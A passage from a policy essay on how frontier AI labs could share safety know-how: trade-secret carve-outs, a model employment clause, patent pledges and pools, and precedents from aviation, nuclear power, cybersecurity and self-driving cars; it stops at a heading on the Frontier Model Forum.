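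Thurnherr also warns of a research "monoculture" if everyone relies on the same methods. The worry is reasonable for evaluations, because five labs with the same blind spot would all miss the same danger. It is less serious for classifiers that block dangerous requests. An attacker who tries all five labs gets five separate chances if their classifiers differ, but gains nothing from trying more than one lab if the classifiers all fail on the same requests.

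A cheap safeguard might also lead a careless lab to release a powerful model earlier than it otherwise would. This is probably the most serious objection, and nobody has measured how often such early releases happen. But the objection applies equally to publishing safety research, and few people in the field want labs to stop publishing it.

Taken together, these points favor sharing classifier methods with other labs and testers in confidence. The case for publishing everything is weaker.

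### Whether labs would still invest

If rivals get a technique for free, the lab that would have funded its development may decide not to. Whether this happens depends on how much the lab gains from using the technique and how much from being the only one to have it.

Suppose a safety technique costs Lab A 10 to develop, in arbitrary units, and gives it a benefit of 9 when used in its own products. Secrecy is worth another 4 to Lab A if it is permanent, or 2 if it lasts six months. Each of Lab A's four rivals gains 6 if it gets the technique immediately, or 4 if it gets it after six months.

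If Lab A can keep the technique secret permanently, it earns 9 + 4 − 10 = 3, so it develops it. With six months of secrecy, it earns 9 + 2 − 10 = 1 and still develops it, and the rivals gain 16 in total. If it has to share immediately, it would lose 1, so it doesn't develop the technique and nobody gains. The table compares this with a technique whose direct benefit to Lab A is 12.

| Rule | Lab A's net gain (benefit of 9) | All five labs' net gain (benefit of 9) | Lab A's net gain (benefit of 12) | All five labs' net gain (benefit of 12) |
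|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secrecy | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Six months' secrecy | 1 | 17 | 4 | 20 |
| Immediate sharing | −1, so no investment | 0 | 2 | 26 |

If the direct benefit is 12, Lab A would develop the technique under any rule, so the six-month delay only makes its rivals wait. In general, immediate sharing is best when the direct benefit is above 10, and a six-month delay is best when it is between 8 and 10. Between 6 and 8, Lab A would develop the technique only under permanent secrecy, but the total gain would be at most 2.

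Whoever writes an exception has to pick one rule without knowing the benefit of each future technique. If benefits were spread evenly between 6 and 14, the average total gain would be 4 under permanent secrecy, 14.25 with a six-month delay and 13 with immediate sharing. The short delay and immediate sharing are fairly close, and both are much better than permanent secrecy. These figures are invented and count only the labs' gains, not the public's gains from safer models.

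They also show why a subsidy might work. In the first case, Lab A refuses to develop the technique under immediate sharing because it would lose 1, even though its rivals would gain 24. With a tax break worth slightly more than 1, Lab A would develop it.

Labs probably gain little by keeping some safety techniques secret. Another commenter on the closed-door research post, writing as a corporate customer, would pay for a reliable model but not for one with a slightly lower risk of causing a catastrophe, since a catastrophe would harm customers and non-customers alike. A lab whose customers think this way can't earn much from exclusive use of a method that prevents disasters, so an exception for safety research would cost it little. For the same reason, it may not invest much in such methods under any rule.

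Secrecy could become more valuable if governments start to require proof of safety, because the lab that can comply first may win its competitors' customers. The closed-door post describes an interview study by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025), which found that people at self-driving car companies already regarded safety knowledge as a competitive edge rather than as knowledge for the public good. One of them called crash data "the new gold". In the example, tighter rules would raise the 4 that Lab A gains from permanent secrecy and give it more reason to resist a carve-out. Labs would therefore give up less by agreeing to a carve-out before the rules tighten.

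Labs in California keep large safety teams even without non-competes, but they can still sue over the most specific secrets. An exception for safety research would remove that protection. Lab A might respond by telling fewer of its employees how the classifier works, which would make it harder for the others to do their jobs.

### Relabelling

Under an exception for safety research, Lab A would have a reason to call a method capability research, and a researcher taking it to a rival would have a reason to call it safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can accurately be described as either.

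The EU's AI Act shows the risk of an exception based on purpose. It exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies could reorganize commercial projects as research to escape the act, because the exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research and the same team sometimes does both kinds of work. The closed-door research post predicts a similar response to any law that made labs publish their safety research. Labs might describe the research as capabilities work, or do less of it.

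Departing employees could abuse an exception too. xAI described a presentation by Xuechen Li that mixed behavior training with general training recipes, though OpenAI denies that Li gave it. If a former employee did give such a talk, they could argue that an exception for anything with a safety purpose covered most of the slides.

A judge will find it easier to apply an exception based on what the information is about than one based on why the research was done. Whether a document explains "how to set the threshold of a filter that blocks dangerous requests" is a question of fact that an engineer can answer for the judge. An exception for "research intended to make AI safer" depends on motives, which both sides can describe as they please. The narrower wording will miss techniques that nobody has thought of yet, so someone would have to update the list of covered subjects.

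The procedure for claiming secrecy matters as much as the wording of an exception. The RISE Act would require a company to justify each secrecy claim when making it. Hattingh proposes that developers send their redactions to the state attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing from the company and considering other ways to disclose the information.

A departing researcher needs a faster version of this because she has to know what she may say before she starts her new job. An independent expert could examine the information in confidence and decide within weeks whether she may share it. The expert should be cautious about releasing anything closely related to training the main model, because only a mistaken refusal can be corrected later.

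### The Takings Clause

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. Because *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* treated trade secrets as property, a company could challenge a statutory exception on this ground. It could not bring the same challenge against a clause in its own contracts, because it would be giving up its rights voluntarily.

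*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains how a court would approach a takings challenge. A law that eliminates all of a property's economic value is automatically a taking. Otherwise, the court considers how much value the owner lost, whether the owner had reasonably relied on keeping the property, and what kind of action the government took.

A court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets only once. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit considered a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products to protect public health. The two judges in the majority disagreed about why the law was a taking. One thought it was automatically a taking because publication would destroy the secret's whole value. The other would have reserved that automatic rule for land, but thought the law failed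 the three-part test anyway. The Massachusetts law gave the companies no way to claim compensation, whereas the pesticide law in *Monsanto* let companies seek it through arbitration, a system the Supreme Court accepted.

xAI is now testing these rules against California's AB 2013. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data, including where it came from, roughly how much there is and whether it contains personal information. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's complaint that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

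In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard the company's appeal on November 18 and had published no decision by November 28. The appeal also raises a free speech argument, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* suggests that a broad ruling on speech would threaten other disclosure laws more than a ruling on property would.

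Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, expects the property claim to be difficult to sustain, mainly because AB 2013 requires so little detail. A company can say that it filters its data without revealing how. That argument would not defend an exception for safety research against a similar claim, because the purpose of the exception is to let people disclose the methods themselves.

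California's other arguments for AB 2013 would work better for a carve-out. The public has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in knowing the date range of a dataset. A lab also can't claim it relied on permanent secrecy for techniques it develops after the law changes, so a carve-out limited to future techniques would be much safer than one that also covered old ones. AB 2013 reaches back to models released since 2022, and Hattingh considers this one of the weaker points in the state's defence.

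Confidential sharing would also help. Publication by the university ends the secrecy of Lab A's settings, but if four other labs hold them under a duty of confidence, the settings still give Lab A some advantage over everyone else. Lab A would then find it harder to argue that the law had completely destroyed its property. Musser also recommends giving companies a procedure for claiming compensation, which makes a court less likely to strike down the whole statute.

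Even if states added an exception for safety research to their own trade secret laws, Congress would still have to act, because a state can't create a defence to a federal claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA).

### A model clause

An employment contract avoids the constitutional problem and could take effect immediately. The following clause is an illustration, which a lawyer would need to adapt to each country:

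> (a) "Safety know-how" means information about how to test, monitor or restrict the behavior of an AI system, including approaches that failed. It excludes code, data, model weights and anything that would mainly help someone make a model more capable. (b) The Employee may use and disclose safety know-how from six months after the Company first used or tested it, or the Employee reported it to the Company in writing, whichever is earlier. If publication would help someone defeat a safeguard still in use, the Employee may share it only in confidence, with organisations that build or test AI systems. (c) The Employee may warn such organisations in confidence about a weakness that could affect their systems, 30 days after reporting it to the Company. (d) The Company will not bring trade secret, patent or breach of contract claims against the Employee, or anyone who receives information under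 this clause, for using that information. (e) No non-compete or garden leave will delay the Employee's move to safety work at a university or nonprofit that does not train frontier models. (f) If the parties disagree about what this clause covers, an independent expert will decide within 30 days, and the Employee may rely on the decision.

The clause would change the researcher's position on most of the six items:

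1. The published method was already free of trade secret claims. The clause would also protect her and her new employer if Lab A later obtained a patent on it.
2. She could take most of the unpublished settings to any of the three employers as soon as she left, because Lab A had used them for more than six months. A setting it introduced last month would have to wait another five. The university could publish advice on choosing a threshold, but probably not the exact threshold Lab A still uses.
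3. She could describe the failed approaches in detail once they were six months old. She could also write the account down, which she would hardly dare to do today because Lab A might find it in a lawsuit.
4. The code and training data would stay with Lab A. Other organisations could get them only if Lab A chose to license or release them.
5. The monitoring idea would become available six months after she reported it. If she did so on her last day, the university could start work on it half a year later without fear of a patent claim from Lab A. She would have a reason to report the idea instead of hiding it.
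6. She could tell the rival and the nonprofit about the weakness 30 days after reporting it to Lab A. She still couldn't publish the prompt while it worked.

The hardest disputes would be over the last part of term (a). If she had learned how to train the main model itself to refuse dangerous requests, the expert would have to decide whether that knowledge mainly made the model safer or better. Some decisions would be wrong, but she would have an answer before starting the new job rather than two years into a lawsuit.

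A lab that adopted the clause alone would give know-how to its rivals and get none back. It might still find recruiting easier, since researchers who care about safety would presumably prefer a contract that lets them keep using what they learn. It could also apply the clause only to researchers who move to universities, nonprofits, or employers that offer their own staff the same terms. Suppose each of the five labs in the earlier example develops one technique with a direct benefit of 9. A lab that stays outside and keeps its technique secret permanently earns 3. If all five join, each earns 1 from its own technique and 16 from the other four, although in practice the techniques would arrive only as fast as people changed jobs.

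## Patent pledges and patent pools

The patent promise in the model clause would protect one departing employee and the people she shares safety know-how with. Some companies have made similar promises to everyone, and governments have sometimes forced companies to share their patents. These cases help show how far patent promises could help build a safety commons, a body of safety techniques that several organisations may use on agreed terms. The arrangements differ in who may use the invention and whether the owner can later withdraw permission.

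| Arrangement | Who may use the invention | Usual terms | Can the owner withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent pledge | Anyone who meets the conditions | Free | Depends on the wording and on whether users relied on it |
| Free license | Anyone who accepts the license | Free, with conditions such as keeping a copyright notice | Only as the license allows |
| Patent pool | Members or approved licensees | A shared scale of fees, sometimes zero | Only as the pool's agreement allows |
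| Compulsory license | Whoever a government or court authorizes | Payment that the government or court sets, sometimes zero | No |
| Dedication to the public domain | Everyone | None | No |

### Volvo's seat belt

The history of the three-point seat belt is more complicated than the popular account, in which Volvo invented the belt in 1959 and let anyone use the patent for free, and carmakers everywhere adopted it.

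Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer, applied for a Swedish patent in August 1958 and an American one in August 1959. *Safety belt*, the American patent, was granted in 1962. Its only two claims cover a particular layout, with one anchor near the shoulder, one on the floor at each side of the seat, and a chest strap and hip strap that form a continuous loop. The patent cites an earlier American belt that also combined shoulder and lap straps, so carmakers could fit other designs without Volvo's permission. According to the Swedish power company Vattenfall, Volvo's belt built on research that Vattenfall engineers had done to protect their company's drivers.

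In a 2009 press release, Volvo Cars wrote that it "immediately" made the seat belt patent available to all carmakers. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* places the decision around 1963. Neither account quotes a waiver or gives its terms, so Volvo may have made a binding promise or simply chosen not to sue. The popular line that the belt had more value as a free life-saving tool comes from an article published about half a century later.

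Seat belts spread quickly in Sweden, and by 1961 more than three-quarters of new cars there had them, according to the German patent office in DPMA's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*. But according to Vattenfall's history, its own diagonal belt was the standard type until the mid-1960s, so many of the belts in those cars were probably not Bohlin's design.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, required seat belts in all new passenger cars from January 1968. According to Air University, continuous-loop three-point belts became compulsory for the 1974 model year, about fifteen years after Volvo introduced its belt. A survey cited by the National Academies found that only about 11% of American drivers wore belts in 1979, the year Bohlin's US patent ran out. West Germany made wearing belts compulsory in 1976, but only about 60% of people complied until fines began in 1984, when the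 figure rose above 90%.

The seat belt was easy to share because an engineer could build one from the patent's text and drawings, but free access didn't create demand for it. When Vattenfall asked carmakers to fit belts in the 1950s, the carmakers showed little interest and argued that belts would frighten motorists. A lab might be just as reluctant to adopt a free safety technique that annoys its customers.

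### Moderna's pledge

In October 2020 the vaccine maker Moderna announced that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines to fight the pandemic. In March 2022 it limited this promise to vaccines for 92 low- and middle-income countries, and later that year it sued Pfizer and BioNTech.

In *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), England's High Court held that Moderna's pledge had given Pfizer and BioNTech permission to use its patents, but that Moderna could withdraw it and had done so in March 2022. The pledge wasn't a contract, and the two companies accepted that they hadn't relied on it when making their vaccine. The judge also gave weight to standard wording for investors at the end of Moderna's announcement, under which its forward-looking statements were "neither promises nor guarantees".

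The law professor Contreras (2024) objects in *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate* that this wording exists to prevent lawsuits by shareholders and almost certainly played no part in Moderna's original idea. He argues that the pledge should have lasted until the World Health Organization ended the emergency in May 2023, fourteen months later. That is the more natural reading of "while the pandemic continues". But Pfizer and BioNTech later lost their appeal against the ruling that they had infringed one of the patents, as *Pfizer, BioNTech lose UK appeal in Moderna patent case* (The Sun, Malaysia) reported, so Moderna can claim damages on sales after March 2022.

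A company can write a firmer promise. In a 2013 pledge to users of open-source software, Google listed the patents covered, made the pledge irrevocable except against people who sue it over patents, and promised to hold any buyer of the patents to the same terms.

### The aircraft pool of 1917

When the United States was about to enter the First World War, the Wright-Martin company owned the Wright brothers' main patent and wanted other aircraft manufacturers to pay a 5% royalty. Its rival Curtiss also had patents. In March 1917, the government's aeronautics committee proposed a patent pool with a 1.25% royalty. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, the manufacturers resisted until the committee promised them more orders and threatened to take the patents by condemnation (compulsory purchase). Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed in June and immediately received contracts worth millions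 of dollars.

*Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* records that the pool began in July and soon held nearly 200 patents. Each manufacturer paid $1,000 to join and a $200 royalty on each plane, later cut to $100. Of the original $200, Wright-Martin received $135 and Curtiss received $40.

*Patent Wars Sidebar* disputes the claim, often made in popular histories, that the pool ended a patent war that had crippled American aviation. Manufacturers had repeatedly told the government that they could fill larger orders if it placed them. European companies typically paid royalties of more than 5% for aircraft patents, and the US military was already paying 18% on machine guns. Ron Katznelson and John Howells argued in 2015 that the government had used its power as the main buyer to get the patents cheaply. The royalty figures support their argument, though the pool also saved the government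 from negotiating over each patent separately.

Some manufacturers resented the aircraft pool too. The lawyer and politician Hays (1955), in *The memoirs of Will H. Hays*, complained that companies without engineers could take advantage of other companies' development work for a small fee. Labs might make the same complaint about a pool for safety techniques. Congress investigated the aircraft pool several times, and an antitrust settlement ended it in 1975.

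Today the US government can use any patented invention, or have a contractor use it, without threatening condemnation. Under Section 1498, the owner can only claim compensation from the government. The law doesn't always protect contractors from patent claims, however. Bloomberg's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026) reports that Moderna agreed to pay $950 million over technology in its vaccine, and may owe up to $1.3 billion more if an appeals court confirms that the law mostly didn't protect it.

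### The Medicines Patent Pool

The international health agency Unitaid founded the Medicines Patent Pool in 2010. Each participating drug company licenses a medicine to the pool for a list of mostly poorer countries, and the pool sublicenses it to generic manufacturers that meet quality standards. Unlike members of the aircraft pool, the drug companies don't exchange patents with each other. The pool publishes the terms, and royalties are low or zero. The drug company can still charge high prices in rich countries, so the arrangement costs it much less than a general waiver would.

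Evaluations of the pool have been favorable, with some qualifications. Sébastien Morin, who worked for the pool, and colleagues estimated in 2022 that its license for the HIV drug dolutegravir would save about $3.1 billion and prevent about 152,000 deaths by 2032. The estimate comes from a model that compares outcomes under the license with hypothetical outcomes without it. Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman studied actual licensing and sales, and found that generic companies took out many more licenses once a drug entered the pool. The effect on sales was much smaller, because companies didn't start selling in all of the many countries the licenses covered.

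Chemists can usually work out how to make an HIV pill, but vaccines require more know-how. In 2021 the World Health Organization and the Medicines Patent Pool backed a project at Afrigen, a South African company, to make vaccines like Moderna's and teach manufacturers in other countries. Moderna's pledge not to enforce its patents was still in force, but the company wouldn't share its manufacturing know-how. Afrigen's scientists worked from public information and had made a laboratory-scale version by early 2022, more than a year after rich countries began vaccinating people.

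### The Bell settlement

In 1949 the US government sued the Bell telephone companies for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. Under the 1956 settlement, Bell had to license all of its nearly 8,000 existing patents without charge.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) examines whether other companies then built on Bell's inventions. It compares how often those companies' later patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited closely matched patents that Bell didn't own. The settlement increased citations to Bell's patents by 17% over the first five years, or about 1,000 in total. More than two-thirds of the increase came from young and small companies and individual inventors. In a VoxEU summary, the researchers roughly estimated that the extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's dollars.

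Watzinger and colleagues (2020) found that the 1956 consent decree, which required Bell to license its existing patents for free, led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Bell still dominated telephone equipment and supplied its own network, so a competitor with a free license had few customers to sell to. Opening a frontier lab's patents might similarly help startups in neighboring fields more than its direct competitors. The analogy is limited, though, because Bell had patented thousands of inventions, while labs leave most of their safety techniques unpatented.

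Bell had also taught people to use some of its technology. In 1952 it gave a nine-day course on making transistors to about 40 companies that had each paid $25,000 towards a license. The course included a factory visit, and Bell later turned the material into a manual that engineers nicknamed "Mother Bell's Cookbook".

### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI first published its patent pledge on October 11, 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024). The current page, *Our approach to patents* (2025), commits OpenAI "to only use our patents defensively" as long as the other party does not threaten or assert a claim against the company, start a proceeding, help anyone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

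The condition about harm could exclude many people. In MBHB's *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024), patent lawyers argue that it could cover competing with OpenAI or even criticizing it. A court might reject that reading because it would leave the pledge protecting almost nobody. But a nonprofit that publishes a jailbreak for an OpenAI model arguably harms the company. The condition about claims isn't limited to patent claims, so a researcher who helps someone sue OpenAI over something else might also lose the pledge's protection.

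The MBHB lawyers also warn that OpenAI can withdraw the statement at any time and that it probably wouldn't bind a buyer of the patents. Their claim that the statement would be no defence in court is too strong, at least in England, where Moderna's pledge protected Pfizer and BioNTech for the seventeen months before Moderna withdrew it. *OpenAI's patent pledge* (2025), a journal article that applies the Moderna ruling to OpenAI, concludes that the pledge is difficult to rely on because its conditions are broad and it states no duration. An organisation that relies on it should keep a record of doing so.

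OpenAI gives up little with its patent pledge. Lawyers at MBHB found only 11 granted US patents in its name in October 2024, while Microsoft had received more than 1,800 in 2023 alone. Anthropic had about seventeen groups of related patents, according to the patent analysts PatentVest, and had bought nearly all of them. The one it filed itself covers an agent that operates a computer. Law professor Shubha Ghosh points out in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge* that OpenAI can still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts, which protect far more of its work.

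### Openly licensed safety material

Labs and governments have also released safety documents, code and models that others can use immediately. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company wants its models to behave. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect is software for running evaluations, and Anthropic's Petri uses AI agents to look for bad behavior in a model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Meta's Llama Guard are classifiers that anyone can download, but their license terms differ.

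| Material | License | Main conditions | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution, Model Spec | CC0, a public domain dedication | None | Not included |
| Inspect, Petri | MIT | Keep the copyright notice | Not mentioned |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Apache 2.0 | Keep notices and mark changes | Included, but the patent license ends if the user brings a patent suit over the software |
| Llama Guard | Meta's Llama license | Follow Meta's usage policy; companies with over 700 million monthly users need separate permission | Included, but the license ends if the user sues over intellectual property in Llama |

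Google DeepMind would need Meta's permission to use Llama Guard, because Google has far more than 700 million monthly users, the threshold in Meta's license. A lab could publish a training method under CC0 and still enforce a patent on it, because CC0 expressly excludes patent rights.

These releases also pass on different amounts of knowledge. A rival that copies Claude's constitution learns what Anthropic wants from the model, but not how Anthropic trains the model to behave that way. OpenAI didn't release the training data for gpt-oss-safeguard, but the finished classifier reflects whatever its team learned about good data and settings. Although attackers can also download the classifier, a six-person nonprofit can run it without repeating that work. This probably helps the nonprofit more than permission to use a patented method would.

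### What a pledge would free

Suppose Lab A made a firm pledge never to enforce its patents against anyone doing AI safety work. Patents are already public, so the pledge would remove a legal obstacle but wouldn't reveal any new techniques. It would help the researcher mainly with the published method, because she and her new employer could use it without worrying that Lab A had an unpublished patent application covering it.

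The pledge could also help with her monitoring idea. If Lab A owned and patented it, the university could still use the method. But if Lab A kept it secret, the pledge wouldn't apply.

The unpublished settings would stay secret. American law requires patent applicants to describe the best way they know of carrying out an invention, but since 2011 courts have been unable to invalidate a patent for omitting it. Lab A might also have applied before it found the best settings. Patents rarely describe failed approaches in any detail, and the weakness in Lab A's safeguards isn't an invention.

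Copyright and trade secret law would still protect the code and training data. Lab A could release them under a license like Apache 2.0, which would let the researcher use them anywhere, though the lab might reasonably hold back the data that shows how people get past its filter. Even a full release might not include the team's reasons for choosing one threshold over another or abandoning an approach after four months. Someone from the team would have to explain those, as Bell's engineers did for the companies that came to learn about transistors.

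## Protected exchanges of safety knowledge

Lab A's engineers could explain the classifier to another lab without publishing anything. Lab A would first want to know that the other lab would share something useful in return and keep the explanation confidential. Airlines, nuclear power companies and computer security teams have set up exchanges that offer some assurance of both, and the frontier labs have begun to build their own.

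### Swapping secrets

Labs are more likely to swap safety techniques than to sell them, but in a swap each side has to judge the other's information before seeing it, a problem Kenneth Arrow described. Suppose Lab A offers Lab B its classifier settings in return for a method of detecting when a model is hiding its intentions. Lab A can't tell whether the method works until Lab B reveals it. Lab B could also leave out an important detail, and Lab A might not notice for months.

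Suppose also that each lab gains 6, in arbitrary units, from the other's technique and loses 2 by letting a competitor have its own. An honest swap leaves each lab 4 better off. But a lab that receives a working technique and hands over a useless one gains 6, while the lab it cheated loses 2. In a single swap, each lab does better by cheating, whether or not the other cheats, so neither has a reason to share.

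The incentives change if the labs expect to swap every year. Cheating earns an extra 2 once and then costs 4 a year if the other lab notices and refuses to deal again. Exchanges between competitors therefore tend to be standing bodies with rules. They usually have some or all of these features:

- Limited membership. The members can expel a company that cheats, and outsiders don't learn the secret.
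- Confidentiality. Members owe each other a duty of confidence, so what they disclose can remain a trade secret.
- Restricted use. The recipient may use the information to make its models safer, for example, but not to improve its products in other ways.
- A trusted intermediary. An independent body can check that both techniques work before releasing either, or combine the members' data without revealing who supplied what.
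- Immunity from punishment. A company or employee who reports a mistake doesn't face a penalty because of the report.

A lab that shares a secret with everyone loses trade secret protection for it. If every frontier lab had Lab A's settings, Lab A could call them a trade secret only by pointing to startups or foreign developers that still lacked them.

Limits on the use of information are hard to enforce once engineers have learned it. Some commercial NDAs contain a "residuals clause", which lets the recipient use whatever its staff remember without looking at the documents. Lab A would probably refuse such a clause because its settings are easy to remember. Lab B would probably want one, since otherwise Lab A might sue whenever Lab B's classifier improved. A cautious lawyer at Lab B might prefer that its engineers not hear the settings at all.

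### Aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the air traffic controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

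The US Federal Aviation Administration started a safety reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over the collection of reports in 1976. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), pilots, controllers and others describe their own mistakes and the hazards they notice. NASA removes the names before adding reports to a public database, which universities and foreign airlines can also search.

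A federal regulation bars the FAA from using safety reports sent to NASA to punish anyone, except where the reports concern accidents or crimes. Under a separate FAA policy, a pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it in another way, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had not committed another in the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

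Airlines share more detailed data through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which began in 2007. They send flight recorder data and crew reports to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. MITRE lets each airline compare itself with the group but doesn't identify the others. Contracts govern what participants may do with the data, and federal law limits what the FAA may release to the public. Analysts can use the combined data to find an airport where crews from many airlines get warnings that they are too close to the ground, even if each airline has seen only a few.

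The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that this sharing saves lives. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an industry and government group, reported that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. But most of that decade came before ASIAS, and airlines were also installing better equipment to warn crews about terrain. Because ASRS reports are voluntary, they can't show how common a mistake is. They can still reveal a hazard before anyone dies, as United's near miss could have done.

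Frontier labs have less in common than airlines do. Airlines buy similar aircraft from a few manufacturers and use the same airports, so a safety lesson from one airline often applies directly to another and reveals little about how the first makes money. Each frontier lab builds its own models, and an honest account of why a safeguard failed may reveal how the model works.

Immunity would also be worth less to a lab than to a pilot. The FAA can end a pilot's career, so pilots value its promise not to punish them. American labs don't need a license to train a model, and they may worry more about lawsuits and bad publicity, which a regulator's promise wouldn't prevent.

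### Nuclear power

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American power companies saw how badly they were sharing experience. Eighteen months earlier, operators at a similar reactor had misread a stuck valve in much the same way, but recovered in time. In December 1979 the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it.

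INPO collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes and sends warnings to its members. It also inspects and rates each plant about every two years. The inspection teams include engineers on loan from other companies, who take the working techniques they see back to their own plants. For example, an engineer who watches another plant's crew rehearse an emergency learns details that would not appear in an incident report.

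The arrangement rests mostly on private contracts. INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential, though the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can read them. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a public interest group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally release such material to the public. The industry's own insurer requires members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums.

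At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure from INPO had more force once a regulator had acted. INPO had criticized the plant privately for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the two top executives soon left.

American reactors ran at less than 60% of capacity in 1980 and have run at around 90% since the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and changes in electricity markets gave owners more reason to keep their plants running. Nobody can separate these causes cleanly, since every company joined INPO at about the same time.

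The power companies had two reasons to cooperate that frontier labs mostly lack. Many were regional monopolies in 1979, so they did not lose customers by helping another company. They also believed that one more serious accident could close every reactor in the country, a shared risk reflected in the title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. A frontier lab may gain customers when a competitor is embarrassed by its own model, although a catastrophe might lead governments to restrict every lab.

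### The 2015 cybersecurity act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest American precedent for a law that protects the exchange of technical defences between competitors. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a server that attackers use, and "defensive measures", which include techniques for detecting or preventing an attack. Companies may share either kind of information with each other and with the government.

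The act protects companies from lawsuits over information sharing that follows its rules, and exempts that sharing from antitrust law. Giving information to the government doesn't waive trade secret protection, and agencies can't release that information under public records law. Regulators generally can't use it to punish the company that supplied it. Recipients must respect any lawful limits the supplier sets on further use. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

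Legal protection alone didn't produce a thriving exchange. The Department of Homeland Security runs a free service that automatically passes indicators between companies and agencies. The department's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major federal contributor had stopped taking part. An earlier review found that many indicators arrived without enough context to be useful. Besides a list of suspicious addresses, a security team needs to know what the attacker was trying to do.

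The act's status is also uncertain. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it that November, and early in 2026 extended it to September 30. A company's protection now depends on another renewal, so before each exchange its lawyers have to check that the act is in force.

Some AI safety information would fit within the act's terms. A method for stopping attackers from stealing model weights is plainly a defence of a computer system. A classifier that blocks requests for instructions on growing a pathogen is harder to fit, because the person asking may not be attacking the computer. The act also leaves existing contracts in place, so it wouldn't release the researcher from her NDA, even for a technique that counts as a defensive measure.

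### Self-driving cars

Competitors don't always share safety data, even when sharing could prevent deaths. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus et al., 2025) found that self-driving car companies that treat safety knowledge as a competitive edge also have practical reasons to withhold it. Records of crashes and near-crashes cost a great deal to prepare and contain much of what a company has learned about making its cars safer. Sharing them caused political fights even inside a single company.

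An airline can report a confusing runway without helping competitors sell tickets, but a self-driving car company that shares its near-crashes gives competitors hard test cases that it paid to collect. Lab A's training data would be valuable to a rival in the same way, particularly the real attempts to get past its filter.

Legal duties to report have only partly overcome this reluctance. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. But a company can ask the agency to withhold the description of what happened as confidential business information, which may leave the public aware of a crash but not its cause.

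Sandhaus and colleagues suggest sorting safety knowledge into public and private parts, building tools to share the public part more easily, and helping companies with the cost of preparing data. A lab could apply the same approach to a classifier by sharing the types of attack it has seen and keeping customers' conversations private.

### Exchanges between AI labs

The current arrangements differ in what they pass on and who can benefit. Most pass on warnings or test results more clearly than techniques.

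| Arrangement | Warnings and incident data | Working techniques | Universities and smaller labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | Yes | Some | Outside the agreement |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's joint testing, 2025 | Test results | Little | Can read the published results |
| Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Yes, from joint research | Yes, at least to the institute | Can read joint publications |
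| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's cooperation, 2026 | Not public | Not public | No others announced |
| White House accord, 2026 | No duty to share | No duty to share | Six large companies signed |
| Paris declaration, 2026 | Yes, in principle | Possibly testing tools | Some smaller companies signed; a planned repository would be public |

### The Frontier Model Forum

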